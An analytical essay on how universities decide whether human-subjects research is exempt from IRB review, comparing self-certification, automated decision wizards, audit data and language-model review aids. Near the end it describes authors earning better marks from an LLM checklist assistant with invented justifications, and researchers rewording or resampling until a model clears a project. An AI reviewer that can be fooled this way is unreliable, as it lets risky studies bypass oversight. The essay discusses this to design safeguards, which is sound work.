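*An assessment of the human subjects protection review process for exempt research* (Loe, Winkelman and Robertson, 2016) is the fullest study of these policies. It covers the top 50 research institutions by NIH funding. These institutions frequently put exempt research through the same process as non-exempt research, which Loe and colleagues call "over-compliance". They caution that one of their counts may be too high, because many institutions had no clearly stated policy on exempt review. Written policies can also differ from what an office does in practice, and the universities that receive the most NIH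 money may be unusually cautious because they do so much medical research. The study is good evidence that institutions go beyond the rule, but it cannot show whether the additional review prevents any harm.

The evidence on delay is weaker. William Riley, the federal official who told Evans in 2017 that IRBs must still confirm exemptions, also said that they typically do so rapidly. Ohio State's three weeks may be rapid for a busy office, but not for a student with a ten-week term. In the same article, Richard Shweder, an anthropologist at the University of Chicago, described a colleague who had waited months for permission to interview federal judges. The rule in force at the time exempted interviews with appointed public officials on any topic, so the colleague's exemption was about as clear as one could be. However, this is a single story from a campaigner for self-certification.

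The National Academies committee concluded in 2025 that universities sometimes create unnecessary work by adding to federal requirements, and that they could reduce it by keeping closer to the federal text. It also offered the IRB system's exempt, expedited and full categories as a model for matching oversight to risk. The model is sound in principle, but the exempt category may save researchers very little time or effort on a campus where an exempt study needs a full protocol and a three-week wait.

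Mark Schreiner, who chaired the review committee at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, blames inexperienced IRBs rather than federal policy. He said in Relias Media's *Give investigators more authority to approve some protocols* that they are afraid of doing the wrong thing and need to be taught to use the flexibility they already have. Shweder's account partly supports this view. Many universities withdrew their promise to apply the federal rules to research without federal funds, but almost all of them kept applying the rules to it voluntarily. If institutions stay cautious after the government stops asking them to, training alone may not be enough to change them.

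### Why supporters trust the researcher

The AAUP committee asked who should decide whether a project is exempt, and answered, "We say the researcher." Schrag told Relias Media that the committee's reasons have more to do with freedom than with efficiency. The committee argued that nobody needs permission from a "Moral Review Board" to ask a neighbor about voting, and that a researcher who asks the same question should not need it either. It proposed exempting research on autonomous adults if the method carries no more than minimal risk or consists entirely of speech or writing in which both sides take part freely.

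The second condition would exempt even risky interviews, which goes well beyond the Common Rule's current categories. Someone could reject it and still think researchers should apply those categories themselves. The comparison with a neighbor is also imperfect, because a researcher usually keeps records, publishes the results and gains people's trust through a university's name.

The committee's argument about borderline cases bears more directly on who decides. The committee reasoned that researchers and boards will mostly agree about clear cases. When they disagree about whether a risk is minimal, there may be no fact that settles the matter, because "minimal" has no precise threshold, or the necessary evidence may not exist yet. Either way, the committee argued, a board is no better placed to judge than the researcher. This seems right when there is no answer to find. But when evidence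 is merely scarce, an office that has handled hundreds of studies may have seen something relevant that a single researcher has not. The argument also does not address the researcher's conflict of interest, which matters most in doubtful cases.

The committee had a better point about data security. It saw no reason to think that IRB members are especially good at judging how safely a project stores its data. The researcher may well know more about it than the board does in a computing department.

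C. K. Gunsalus, lead author of the 2006 Illinois White Paper on "mission creep" in IRBs, took a more moderate position. Mission creep, also called ethics creep, occurs when ethics review spreads to work it was not set up to cover, or goes into more depth than the risk calls for. In a separate article described by the Illinois News Bureau, Gunsalus argued that boards too often put form over substance, which delays research without making it more ethical. Gunsalus would have departments oversee surveys and informational interviews, with an effective complaint system for misconduct. This is not pure self-certification, since departments would still have oversight. The University of Illinois is stricter about exemptions. Under its *Researcher Guidance*, the IRB makes the determination and the investigator may not.

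At a debate described by Social Science Space (2012), Carl Schneider, who teaches law and medicine at the University of Michigan, argued that regulation is justified only if it prevents demonstrable harm at a proportionate cost. He said that IRB review of social science fails this test. By the same standard, an office that insists on confirming exemptions would have to show that its confirmations prevent harm, and so far there is evidence only that they take time.

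Schneider's 2015 book, *The Censor's Hand*, attacks the whole system, including review of medical research. According to a summary by CBHD, a bioethics center, Schneider argues that IRBs decide badly, delay research that could save lives, and are of doubtful use to subjects. He told Inside Higher Ed that the system was "virtually a model of how to regulate badly". In an excerpt posted by the economist Chris Blattman, he complains that boards may intervene as they wish and need not explain their decisions. The first complaint applies especially to exemptions, because a board that rules on an exemption is deciding the extent of its own authority. A researcher who thinks the board has overreached may have nowhere to appeal, since federal rules allow institutions to offer an appeal but do not require it. But Schneider's case is too broad to support self-certification in particular, because if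 IRBs are beyond repair, letting researchers skip the confirmation step would fix only a small part of the problem.

### Researchers who err or cheat

The AAUP committee granted that researchers could misjudge their own work or lie about it. But it saw no more reason to expect them to deliberately misuse the exemption than to expect them to get a board's approval and then run the study improperly. COGR noted that false answers defeat full review too. A student who conceals that one volunteer is seventeen can conceal it from an office as easily as from a checklist.

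The reply is weaker against honest mistakes. Suppose the student adds a question about mental health without suspecting any risk. An office that reads the questionnaire can see that the answers might damage someone's job prospects. It relies on the researcher to disclose the study's details, but not to recognize their risks. The AAUP answers that such mistakes do less harm than universal review does to research and academic freedom. That may be true, but the committee doesn't estimate either harm.

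Another version of the argument is that universities already trust researchers with more serious judgments. Once a board has approved a risky drug trial, investigators carry it out largely unobserved, and a patient's safety may depend on their noticing a bad reaction in time. If universities can trust a physician with that, the argument goes, they can trust a sociologist to tell whether a survey is anonymous. But other people reviewed the physician's plan before the first patient enrolled, while the sociologist would be deciding whether anyone reviews the plan at all.

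The AAUP proposed safeguards. Institutions or departments could appoint an adviser for novices and anyone in doubt, and departments should keep records of their members' research and its effects on subjects. A university could bring misconduct charges against researchers who knew, or should have known, that their project was too risky to be exempt. That threat would make researchers more careful only if someone was likely to discover the mistake.

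Schrag also argues that the looser rules of 1981 did not lead to widespread unethical research, or at least none that officials cited when they later tightened the rules. In 1980 McCarthy had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar lack of scandal, claiming that social science had few documented abuses because the existing policy worked. Neither inference is safe, because some campuses kept requiring researchers to submit their projects throughout the 1980s, and an absence of reported abuses means little if few people were looking for them.

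### Marymount's rule for AI research

Marymount University in Virginia now applies the submit-first approach to AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* policy requires IRB review for any research using either technology, whether or not it involves human subjects. The university expects that most of these projects may qualify for exemption, but researchers must submit them anyway.

The policy cites two sections of the university's IRB manual, both of which changed in August 2025. According to Marymount University's *IRB Manual Major Changes Summary* (2025), section 1.2, on definitions, now has a note that AI and machine learning require IRB approval whether or not the research involves human subjects. Section 7.10, which is new, requires review for "AI/ML training and secondary data use" and covers de-identification and harms to groups. A historian who uses a language model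 to transcribe old letters is using AI but not training it, and so would seem to need approval under section 1.2 but perhaps not under section 7.10.

A project without human subjects is outside the Common Rule, so it can't fit any of the rule's exempt categories, all of which describe research on people. In a 1995 letter, Ellis reminded institutions that they may not create new exempt categories under the federal regulations. Marymount is free to require review under its own policy, but it then needs its own test for what is exempt, because the federal categories don't cover these projects.

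The change could be large for students. *Institutional Review Board*, a Marymount guide for design students, says that studies using only existing data without identifiable information usually need no IRB approval. If a student now trains a classifier on such data, approval is mandatory. The initial review takes 15 days, and the board will not begin it if the application has significant writing deficiencies, such as grammatical errors or an unclear purpose. Doctoral students are the only students who may lead a study. These requirements apply to IRB applications in general, and Marymount's summary mentions no exception for AI projects that turn out to be exempt.

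Other universities have kept their reviews to research on people. NC State University (2025) tells researchers that its IRB does not regulate many aspects of research using AI, although much of that research will still need approval. West Virginia University's *Worksheet* (2025) is an optional aid for board members assessing AI in non-exempt human research only. The University of Washington applies the existing criteria for human subjects research to studies that involve AI. Marymount University's *Institutional Review Board* (2020) page, last modified in October 2025, describes the board's work as reviewing research that involves human subjects.

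The complaint about ethics creep applies well to Marymount's rule, which requires an application even from people whose work the university expects to exempt. The AAUP's free speech argument does little to help an AI researcher who wants to self-certify, because it concerns conversations between adults who have agreed to talk. The student's volunteers can refuse to read an unpleasant answer, but if the student removes a model's safeguards and posts the model online, others could use it to harm people who never agreed to take part in the research.

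## The case for a decision tool that files a record

A decision tool splits the exemption decision between the institution and the researcher. The institution writes the questions, and the researcher answers them, files the answers and starts work if the result is "exempt". The advantage is that people who know the exemption categories apply their knowledge once, when they write the questions, instead of for every study.

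OHRP's guidance describes a checklist of this kind. Federal agencies proposed a national one in 2015 but later dropped the idea. Several universities have built their own.

### From the first question to the certificate

Iowa State University's *IRB Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) describes one such tool, a web form that leads researchers through a series of questions and certifies exemptions automatically. Suppose the student with the fine-tuned model and twenty volunteers wants to use it.

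The student's project must first meet several conditions. It can't have outside funding. Everyone who deals with the volunteers or their identifiable data must work or study at Iowa State, and nobody on the team may have a conflict of interest related to the research. The volunteers can't include children, prisoners, undocumented immigrants or the researcher's subordinates. The project can't build a store of data for other researchers, which could be a problem if the student hopes to collect ratings over several years and share them. Its leader must be someone the university allows to run research without a supervisor, so the student's professor may have to lead it.

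Several of these conditions don't affect whether a study is exempt. A survey can have a federal grant and a collaborator at another university and still fit an exempt category. Iowa State wants a person to look at such projects anyway, so its wizard deliberately refers some studies that could be exempt. Each condition is a disqualifying question, so one answer is enough to send a project to human review regardless of the others.

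If the project is still eligible, the student picks answers from fixed options and doesn't have to write anything. Text beside the questions defines the terms. The project's leader and the department chair then sign the form. If the answers fit an exempt category that the wizard supports, the leader receives an email naming the exemption. If they don't, a notice appears in the form, and the team must submit an ordinary application for review by staff, who may still find the study exempt.

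Iowa State added another step when it introduced the wizard in September 2024. After submitting the answers, the researcher must describe the study on a separate form. The researcher gets the certificate as soon as they submit this description, so work can begin before anyone reads it. Staff then compare the description with the answers and revoke the certificate if the two conflict. This check could catch a researcher who misread a yes-or-no question but described the study correctly, though not one who left the same fact out of both. The university calls the step temporary and plans to reduce or drop it once staff are confident the form works.

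Putting disqualifying questions first saves time, because one disqualifying answer settles the matter. The later questions can also be simpler, because they don't have to allow for children or prisoners. But a researcher who is turned away at once can easily tell which answer was responsible, and may be tempted to go back and change it. An institution could discourage this by recording abandoned attempts as well as completed ones.

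### The wizard pilot

The main test of such a tool in the United States came from the Federal Demonstration Partnership, in which 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal money try out ways to reduce paperwork. In 2014 it began a pilot to test whether investigators could use an automated tool, the Exempt Wizard, to accurately decide whether their own studies were exempt. COGR called this wizard promising but not extensively tested. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research*, its designers closely followed OHRP's published flowcharts.

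The pilot ended in 2017 and covered 542 cases from 10 universities that had volunteered. Each case went through the wizard, and the university's IRB judged it independently. Investigators took less than 15 minutes on average to answer the questions and get a result. The table shows the outcomes; figures marked "about" are calculated from the published totals and percentages.

| Outcome | Cases | Share of all 542 |
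|---|---|---|
| Flagged for vulnerable participants, conflicting relationships or other concerns | about 158 | about 29% |
| Flagged because the answers suggested confusion over "research" or "human subjects" | 120 | 22% |
| Fully processed, and the IRB agreed | about 214 | about 39% |
| Fully processed, and the IRB disagreed | about 50 | about 9% |

The 81 percent agreement rate covers only the 264 cases that the wizard processed fully. It referred the other half without a decision. Many of those referrals were probably right, since the wizard was meant to flag studies of children or prisoners and studies in which an instructor recruited students. But the Association's account doesn't give the number of flagged cases that the IRB then found exempt, which a university hoping to free its staff from reviewing exempt studies would want to know.

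Schneider and McCutcheon, who reported the pilot in 2018, thought agreement might have been as high as 94 percent. They reviewed each disagreement and found at least 10 in which the university had applied stricter criteria than the regulations required. In up to 23 others, the investigator had misunderstood the exempt categories. Adding all 33 to the 214 agreements gives 247 out of 264, or 94 percent.

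The two adjustments don't deserve equal weight. In the 10 cases of stricter local criteria, the wizard seems to have applied the federal rule correctly, so it is fair to count them in its favor, which raises agreement to about 85 percent. The 23 misunderstandings should still count as errors, because the wizard's questions should be clear enough to prevent them. The 94 percent figure is therefore best read as an estimate of what clearer questions might achieve.

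The published account also doesn't separate the disagreements in which the wizard was stricter than the IRB from those in which it was more lenient, and that split matters more than the total. About 40 disagreements remain after the 10 strict cases are set aside. The wizard would have wrongly exempted about 15 percent of the cases it fully processed if it had exempted all 40 studies and the IRB had been right to want review, but none if it had been stricter than the IRB every time. It probably did wrongly exempt at least some studies, because the pilot exposed a gap in the questions that could let risky studies through.

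Two features of the pilot limit how far its results apply to other institutions. All ten universities volunteered, and the National Academies warned in 2025 that the Partnership's pilots can overrepresent well-resourced universities because smaller ones may not be able to afford to take part. The IRB also judged every case, and an investigator who knows it will do so has little to gain from slanting an answer. The pilot therefore tested whether investigators understood the questions, but it provided much less evidence of how they would answer if nobody checked.

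### The missing question about sensitive data

The wizard did not adequately screen for surveys and interviews that collect sensitive information along with people's identities. Such studies need limited IRB review if disclosure could harm the people who answered, but one that recorded names next to reports of drug use might have passed.

A badly written question gives every researcher who uses the form the same wrong result until somebody changes it, whereas an administrator who overlooks a risk in one study may notice it in the next. But the people who run the form can fix the question for everyone at once, which is much easier than changing the habits of a dozen reviewers.

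In the redesigned wizard, a researcher whose study collects identifiers must say whether it will also collect information about drug and alcohol use, explicit sexual behavior, mental illness, criminal behavior, immigration status or personal finances. If so, the study goes to the IRB. The researcher answers a question about subject matter instead of judging harm, and can do so without thinking about liability or reputation. The list will sometimes send harmless studies to the IRB and miss ones that could do harm. A survey of what named adults spend on coffee might go to the IRB for no good reason. If the student with the fine-tuned model asks named undergraduates whether they have used a chatbot to cheat in a course, the answers could damage their education, but none of the six topics clearly applies.

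The designers also narrowed the wizard to surveys, questionnaires, interviews, classroom research and secondary use of data. It now rules out the other exempt categories at the start, so investigators have fewer chances to choose the wrong one. They moved all the disqualifying questions to the beginning too. At a live demonstration, an investigator learned in under four minutes that their project was ineligible.

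Their last change addressed the 120 cases of confusion. The new version explains "research" and "human subjects" by contrasts, such as the difference between information about a person and information that isn't. The student's project depends on that distinction, since a volunteer's score for a model's answer may be information about the model alone. The explanation will help with ordinary surveys, but it may not settle the student's case, because IRB staff could disagree about it too.

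The Partnership then began a second comparison between the new wizard and human reviewers. Temple University's *IRB Wizard* lists Harvard, Michigan and New York University among the participants. Researchers at Temple answered the wizard's questions, received an "unofficial determination" and a reference number, and copied the number into their usual IRB application. If the trial succeeded, the Partnership would let universities run the wizard on their own systems. Temple's instructions give no results. This trial also had the same weakness as the first, because every participant still expected the IRB to read the application.

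### Campuses where the researcher can start at once

The University of California, Irvine, adopted a decision tool without waiting for the second trial. Its *Streamlining IRB Exempt Research Review* (2018) announced that lead researchers could use the tool to determine their own exemptions from April 2, 2018. They log in to the university's review system, complete the form and may begin as soon as they submit it.

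At first, Irvine sent a confirmation email after each submission. UC Irvine's *Exempt Self-Determination Process* explains that researchers took the email to mean that the IRB was reviewing their work, asked when the review would come, and delayed their studies while they waited. People who have spent years asking for permission evidently keep waiting for it even when a policy says they don't need it. Irvine stopped sending the email, and a completed study now stays marked "submitted".

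Irvine also doesn't let researchers pass the responsibility to the IRB. The office returns any study that is eligible for self-determination, according to UC Irvine's *The Exempt Self Determination Process at UCI* (2024). The same letter tells research sponsors that a completed self-determination counts as official confirmation of the exemption. In return, the researcher gives assurances that the information is accurate, that the department chair has discussed it, and that the research team will keep the form, consent documents and data collection materials for ten years after the study ends. Minor changes need no new filing, so the student could reword a question right away and note the change, whereas Ohio State would require a new submission.

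The conditions at Irvine have become stricter over time. UC Irvine's *IRB Review of Human Subjects Research* (2022) excluded health records, research abroad, financial interests, and the deliberate recruitment of children or prisoners. UC Irvine's *Exempt Self-Determination & UROP* adds the university's own student and employment records, observations of clinical care, and research supported by the Department of Energy. It also limits secondary research to publicly available material from outside the university, while the earlier policy allowed other kinds. A benign behavioral intervention must now end within a single day.

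Some researchers may still complete the form when they shouldn't. UC Irvine's *Access to Protected Health Info (PHI) ≠ Self Determination of Exemption* reminds them that work with health records is ineligible. If a researcher indicates that a study involves such records, text in the form should tell them that they need IRB review. Irvine urges people to read all the text before starting and warns that the IRB will not approve a study retroactively. These warnings work only if the researcher notices them. A form that blocked the submission would be a stronger safeguard and easy to build.

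UC Merced, another campus of the same university, introduced a similar tool in December 2022. UC Merced's *Self Exemption Determination* (2022) borrows so heavily from Irvine that parts still refer to Irvine's staff. Merced does send a letter acknowledging each submission. It also excludes studies about self-harm, suicide, illegal behavior "or other sensitive topics", while Irvine relies on the legal condition about harmful disclosure. Naming the topics makes the form easier to answer, but "other sensitive topics" leaves the researcher to judge what is sensitive, and a fixed question was supposed to remove that kind of judgment.

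The University of Utah's *Exempt Research: Guided Exemption* (2025) describes an algorithm in the application system that offers an automatic determination to some studies, mostly surveys and interviews with adults. Researchers can't request this route, and those offered it may choose a human reviewer instead. With the automatic route, they still wait for a letter, but no person writes it. They must attach their questionnaires and any consent script, although no reviewer reads them before the letter goes out. The university can therefore examine those documents later, as well as the researcher's yes-or-no answers.

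At the University of Oregon, staff verify every self-assessment, so the tool determines only which forms the researcher fills in. Those forms cover only what staff need to apply the exemption criteria, which is an improvement on a full protocol, but researchers must also submit changes to their studies. The tool may reduce mistakes and shorten applications, but researchers still can't begin until staff have verified their self-assessments.

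Irvine's arrangement also seems to satisfy journals. In *Neuropsychiatric complications and associated management in adolescent and young adult cancer survivors*, Agapito, Ng and colleagues reported that their study had gone through Irvine's self-determination process and that they had not sought ethical approval. Others had already de-identified the data they used, so the case was easy.

UC Irvine's *IRB EQUIP TIPS Do You Need IRB Review* promises routine checks of whether self-determinations are accurate. Neither Irvine nor any of the other campuses appears to have published the results. Irvine has run its tool for years, which suggests that the university considers it safe enough, but outsiders have no error rate to judge it by.

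### What happened to the workload at Wisconsin

The University of Wisconsin-Madison has at least published figures on its workload. Its tool is used to determine whether a project is research at all, a question that comes before exemption. Hospitals often run projects meant only to improve their own procedures, and these quality improvement projects usually fall outside the Common Rule. By about 2012 the health sciences IRB was getting so many requests to confirm this that handling them was a full-time job for one reviewer. Many of the people asking had never used the IRB's system before.

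Gretchen Anding, the IRB's assistant director, built a decision tree from the questions that staff asked over the phone or in person, and the university's lawyers approved the idea of letting project leaders certify the answer themselves. Relias Media's *Self-certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research* reports that formal submissions fell 30 percent in the first year and another 30 percent in the second. If the second fall was measured from the lower number, submissions were down by about half after two years. Anding's office used the saved time to work on exemptions and expedited reviews.

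A fall in submissions would look the same whether the tool had correctly turned away quality improvement projects or wrongly turned away research. Anding said that people had misread the questions a few times and certified projects that were research, but that another office stopped them and sent them back. The IRB then found and rewrote the question that had caused the confusion. This is a good way to improve a form, but it reveals only the mistakes that another office caught. For the first four years, the IRB couldn't track even basic information about who was using the tool.

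The distinction between quality improvement and research is also hard to reduce to a set of questions. *Modernizing the Institutional Review Board Process for Implementation Science* reviews the checklists that other hospitals and universities use for this purpose and finds that their categories remain subjective. A checklist can classify a project as quality improvement, and the committee can then judge it to be research. Each institution also writes its own checklist, so the same project may need a submission at one hospital but not at another. The paper proposes replacing these checklists with standard tools.

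A national tool could reduce that variation, and the National Academies included one among their 2025 options. Researchers would enter the type of study, the participants and the source of funding, answer yes-or-no questions, and receive a list of the regulations that apply. The Department of Health and Human Services would lead the work, possibly using AI. The committee expected the tool to be quick and easy to use, but thought it would work poorly for unusual or interdisciplinary research and would need regular updates.

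This proposal is more modest than the one the agencies made in 2015. The student would learn from a list of regulations that the Common Rule applies, but the list would not count as a finding that the project is exempt, or protect the university if the answer turned out to be wrong. The student would still have to follow the university's own procedure for exemptions.

### A checklist for machine learning papers

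Machine learning researchers already fill in a form with some of these features. NeurIPS requires authors to include a checklist with every paper and can reject a paper without one. Authors answer each item "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. In the item on research with human subjects, they have to state whether the paper describes the risks to participants and whether they obtained IRB approval or the equivalent their country or institution requires.

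The checklist is published with the paper, so readers can challenge its answers, whereas nobody outside Irvine can challenge a form in Irvine's files. But authors complete the checklist after the experiments are over, and their answers don't give them permission to do the work. The item about approval also seems ambiguous for exempt research, because an author who received a letter confirming an exemption and an author who privately concluded that none was needed might both write that IRB approval did not apply.

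Before the 2024 conference, NeurIPS let authors try a language model that read their draft and commented on their checklist answers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, in which authors submitted 234 papers. More than 70 percent of survey respondents found the assistant useful, and 70 percent expected to revise their paper or checklist answers because of it. The most common problems authors reported were inaccuracy, in 20 of 52 responses, and excessive strictness, in 14.

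These figures come from volunteers who wanted help with their papers. Goldberg and colleagues also tested what a less cooperative author could do, and found that invented justifications could earn better marks from the assistant. An author gains nothing by this when the assistant only gives advice, but it would be a serious problem if a good mark allowed the author to skip review.

### What a language model adds to fixed questions

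A fixed questionnaire covers only what its designers thought to ask about. A language model can read a free-text description of a study and may flag that the student plans to ask undergraduates about cheating, even though no question mentions it. It can also suggest a remedy.

*EthicAlly* (Grohmann, 2025) presents a prototype that does this for researchers in the social sciences and humanities. Austrian law doesn't require ethics review in those fields, and many researchers there have trouble finding a committee when a journal or funder asks for a review. A researcher enters the field, the country and a description of the proposal, and the program sends these to Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 AI model from Anthropic. The model is instructed to apply principles such as informed consent and confidentiality to every proposal, and others such as cultural sensitivity where they are relevant. Within about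 a minute, the researcher gets a report with a risk score from 1 to 5 and suggestions for improvement.

Grohmann, who heads a research ethics committee, wants the program to help researchers fix problems before they apply, not to make decisions. This should also save the committee time. Grohmann discusses a more ambitious 2024 proposal by Porsdam Mann and colleagues to train a model on a committee's past decisions and give it access to the institution's policies, so that it could assist with the review itself. Such a model could learn any bias in those decisions, such as a bias against interviews.

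The objection most relevant to exemptions is that a language model may interpret the same proposal slightly differently each time. Grohmann points out that human reviewers vary too, but a researcher can't easily ask five of them in one afternoon and keep the most favorable answer. For example, if a model had a 30 percent chance of clearing a doubtful project on each independent attempt, a researcher who tried up to five times would have an 83 percent chance of being cleared at least once. With fixed questions, the same answers always produce the same result, so the researcher would have to change a fact to get a different one.

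Misstating a fact on a form also leaves better evidence than slanting a description. If the form says that every volunteer is an adult and one is seventeen, an auditor can show that the answer is false. A description that persuades a model by calling disturbing output "occasionally informal" may contain no false statements.

An institution could get the benefit of a model without most of this risk by letting it send projects to review but never clear them. A project would still need an "exempt" result from the fixed questions. The model would then compare the answers with a written description of the project, as Iowa State's staff do now, and refer the project to a person if something did not match. If the model flagged a project by mistake, the result would be a needless referral. If it missed a problem, the outcome would be no worse than under the questionnaire alone, provided that staff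 did not become careless because they assumed the model had checked. Researchers could still reword a description until the model stopped flagging it, so the institution would need to keep every version.

Keeping a useful record is harder with a model. Irvine's researchers must keep their self-determinations for ten years after a study ends. An auditor can run the saved answers through the original questionnaire and see why the study came out as exempt. If a commercial language model had made the decision, the company might have withdrawn it by then, leaving the auditor with only the explanation it gave at the time. Grohmann cites research showing that such explanations don't always reflect how a model reached its answer.

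## Whether researchers or institutions make more mistakes

Having the institution decide whether a project is exempt makes researchers wait, but it is supposed to prevent mistakes. If review offices wrongly exempted as many projects as researchers would on their own, the wait would achieve little. Researchers' conflict of interest is a reason to expect more mistakes from them, but we can't infer from it how many more. A few people have counted institutions' mistakes, but nobody appears to have counted both institutions' and researchers' mistakes on the same projects against an independent standard.

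### How often IRBs exempt the wrong projects

Hall, Feske and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards*, checked whether 313 IRB-approved protocols had received the right level of review. They used OHRP's decision charts as the standard, which turn the regulations into a series of questions, beginning with whether the activity is research. The table's disagreement counts are calculated from the published percentages.

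| Level of review the IRB used | Protocols | Agreement with the charts | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 140 | 97.8% | 3 |
| Expedited | 113 | 93.8% | 7 |
| Exempt | 60 | 75% | 15 |

The IRBs were much less reliable when they exempted a protocol than when they reviewed one. Ten of the 60 exempt protocols needed review, six by the expedited process and four by the full board. Those four are hard to call near misses, because they didn't qualify even for expedited review. The other five disagreements were probably harmless. Most likely, the charts put those projects outside the Common Rule, so the IRBs had exempted work that didn't need an exemption.

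Hall and colleagues concluded that exempt protocols need more scrutiny, and noted that running non-exempt research without IRB approval is serious noncompliance. A supporter of self-certification could reply that an institution had already checked these protocols and still wrongly exempted one in six. That figure doesn't settle the argument, because it doesn't show how often the same researchers would have wrongly declared their own work exempt.

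The protocols appear to come from Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, whose research oversight Min-Fu Tsan, a co-author of the study, has analyzed repeatedly. According to AAHRPP, which accredits research protection programs, the VA allows the IRB's chair, an experienced IRB member or qualified staff to decide that a study is exempt, but does not allow researchers to certify their own studies. Institutions therefore very likely made the ten wrong exemptions.

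With only 60 protocols, even if they were a random sample, the true rate of wrong exemptions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 28 percent. The study probably also overrepresented exempt protocols. They made up 19 percent of the study's sample, but only about 6 percent of the VA's active protocols from 2016 to 2018, according to Tsan (2025), in *Impact of the Revised Common Rule on Enhancing Human Research Subject Protections*. This doesn't undermine the figure of 10 in 60, but it means the table's three rows can't safely be combined into one error rate for the VA.

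The charts are also an imperfect standard. OHRP's *Human Subject Regulations Decision Charts* (2004) warns readers not to treat them as a substitute for the regulations. Someone working from the full text might have classified a few of the ten protocols differently. If the protocols date from before 2019, as seems likely, some might also be exempt today, because the revised rule widened the exempt categories.

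People who favor self-certification usually complain that IRBs are too strict, but they mostly mean the delay and paperwork for exempt studies. An office can impose both and still choose the wrong category, so the complaint is compatible with these results, which seem to suggest that IRBs are too lenient. Only about 10 of the 253 protocols that went through expedited or full review were at the wrong level, and some of those may have needed more review rather than less.

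The VA's own audits appear to show almost no errors. Compliance officers audit roughly a third of active protocols each year. Tsan reports that in more than 31,000 audits between 2016 and 2024, they found one non-exempt protocol that had gone ahead without IRB approval. If even 6 percent of those audits were of exempt studies, and one in six of those studies needed review, the officers should have found about 300. They probably checked whether an exemption was on file without reassessing whether it was correct. VA boards may have improved, but hardly by enough to explain the difference.

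Tsan's data include one mildly reassuring result. The exempt share of VA protocols rose from 6.1 percent in 2016 to 21.9 percent in 2024, while serious, unexpected harms related to research showed no significant trend. However, the count includes only events that an IRB had judged to meet all three criteria, and researchers running exempt studies may have had less contact with an IRB.

### One study at fourteen hospitals

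IRBs also disagree with one another. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, followed one study through 14 hospitals. Nurses in the study filled in surveys and noted on pocket cards the operational failures they met at work. Every hospital received the same protocol and a template for the IRB application. One hospital accepted the approval the coordinating university had already obtained. Of the 13 boards that reviewed the study independently, 11 gave it expedited review and two sent it to the full board.

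This is fairly good agreement, but the circumstances made it more likely. The template came from an application that San Antonio's IRB had approved through expedited review, so the other boards received paperwork designed for expedited approval. They still differed over whether nurses had to sign a consent form. None of them exempted the study, although a survey of adults with anonymous reports seems at least a candidate for exemption. The boards had reason for caution, since the nurses were employees describing problems at work.

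Patel and colleagues also recount a better-known dispute over a project to reduce bloodstream infections from catheters in Michigan hospitals. The experienced IRB at Johns Hopkins University treated the project as exempt. After the results came out, OHRP, the federal regulator, said that Hopkins and the hospitals should have obtained full IRB approval and the patients' consent before they began. The case contributed to a long argument over whether such work is research.

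Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, argues that IRB decisions should at least be consistent. But there is no benchmark for consistency, and a board can be consistently wrong. Rosenfeld adds that variation can be a good sign when the facts differ and the board explains its reasons. Variation also makes decision tools harder to test, because a tool that agrees with one university's IRB may disagree with the IRB across town, even when the tool and the researchers using it are the same.

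### What an agreement rate conceals

The 75 percent agreement on exempt protocols and the 81 percent in the Exempt Wizard pilot measure different things, so they don't show that researchers with a good form do slightly better than IRBs. Hall and colleagues' 75 percent covers only protocols that an IRB had exempted, and they reported how many of those should have had review. The pilot's 81 percent takes into account both cases where the wizard was stricter than the IRB and cases where it was more lenient.

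The two studies also used opposite standards. Hall and colleagues assumed that the federal charts were right and graded the IRBs against them. The pilot's organizers graded the wizard's results against the IRBs' decisions, even though the wizard's designers had closely followed OHRP's charts. If an IRB departed from the charts, Hall and colleagues would count it as the IRB's error, while the pilot's organizers would count it against the wizard. A tool that applied the charts exactly would have agreed with Hall and colleagues' IRBs on only 75 percent of the protocols they exempted.

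Even with a perfect standard, two very different forms can have the same agreement rate. In the invented example below, one university uses a cautious form and another uses a lenient one. Each has 100 projects, of which 80 are really exempt and 20 need review.

| What the project really is | Cautious form: exempted | Cautious form: sent for review | Lenient form: exempted | Lenient form: sent for review |
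|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt (80 projects) | 62 | 18 | 79 | 1 |
| Needs review (20 projects) | 1 | 19 | 18 | 2 |

Each form is right about 81 of the 100 projects, but they make different mistakes. The cautious form wrongly exempts one project and needlessly refers 18, while the lenient form needlessly refers one and wrongly exempts 18, which is nearly all the projects that needed review. A university that worried mainly about dangerous work would want the cautious form, but it couldn't tell that from the accuracy rate, which is the same for both.

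Hall and colleagues' 10 in 60 is a share of exempted projects, so the comparable figures in the example are 1 in 63 for the cautious form and 18 in 97 for the lenient one. The wizard pilot's published results don't include this share, so nobody can say whether its investigators wrongly exempted more or fewer projects than the VA's boards did.

### When the harm falls outside the question

All these counts measure mistakes against the regulations. Two well-known computing studies caused an outcry even though the institutions involved may have applied the regulations correctly.

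Researchers at the University of Minnesota studied whether "hypocrite commits" could get past the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Hypocrite commits, as the researchers called them, are proposed software changes that look helpful but introduce a security flaw. The researchers did not tell the maintainers about the study. In a public clarification in December 2020, they wrote that they had not applied to the university's IRB at the outset because they didn't think the study was human research, and that the IRB later determined that it was not.

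The leaders of the University of Minnesota's computer science department responded on April 21, 2021, in *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021). By then, the university had been banned from contributing to the kernel. The leaders wrote that they had learned the details of the research that day and had suspended it. They promised to investigate "the process by which this research method was approved", but did not specify who had approved it or when.

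Three days later, in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the University of Minnesota researchers apologized and called their method inappropriate. They said they had not asked for permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for the bad changes. On May 9, in *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university's team apologized again for the concerns and extra work that the "inappropriately designed" project had caused.

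If the researchers' account is right, they and the IRB gave the same answer, so it made no difference which of them decided. The answer was defensible, because the researchers could say they were studying how a community handles patches, much as the student's rating study is arguably about the model. But the researchers had deceived the maintainers, who had spent time on a study they hadn't agreed to join. If the IRB had counted the maintainers as human subjects, the deception would have ruled out the exemption for benign behavioral interventions.

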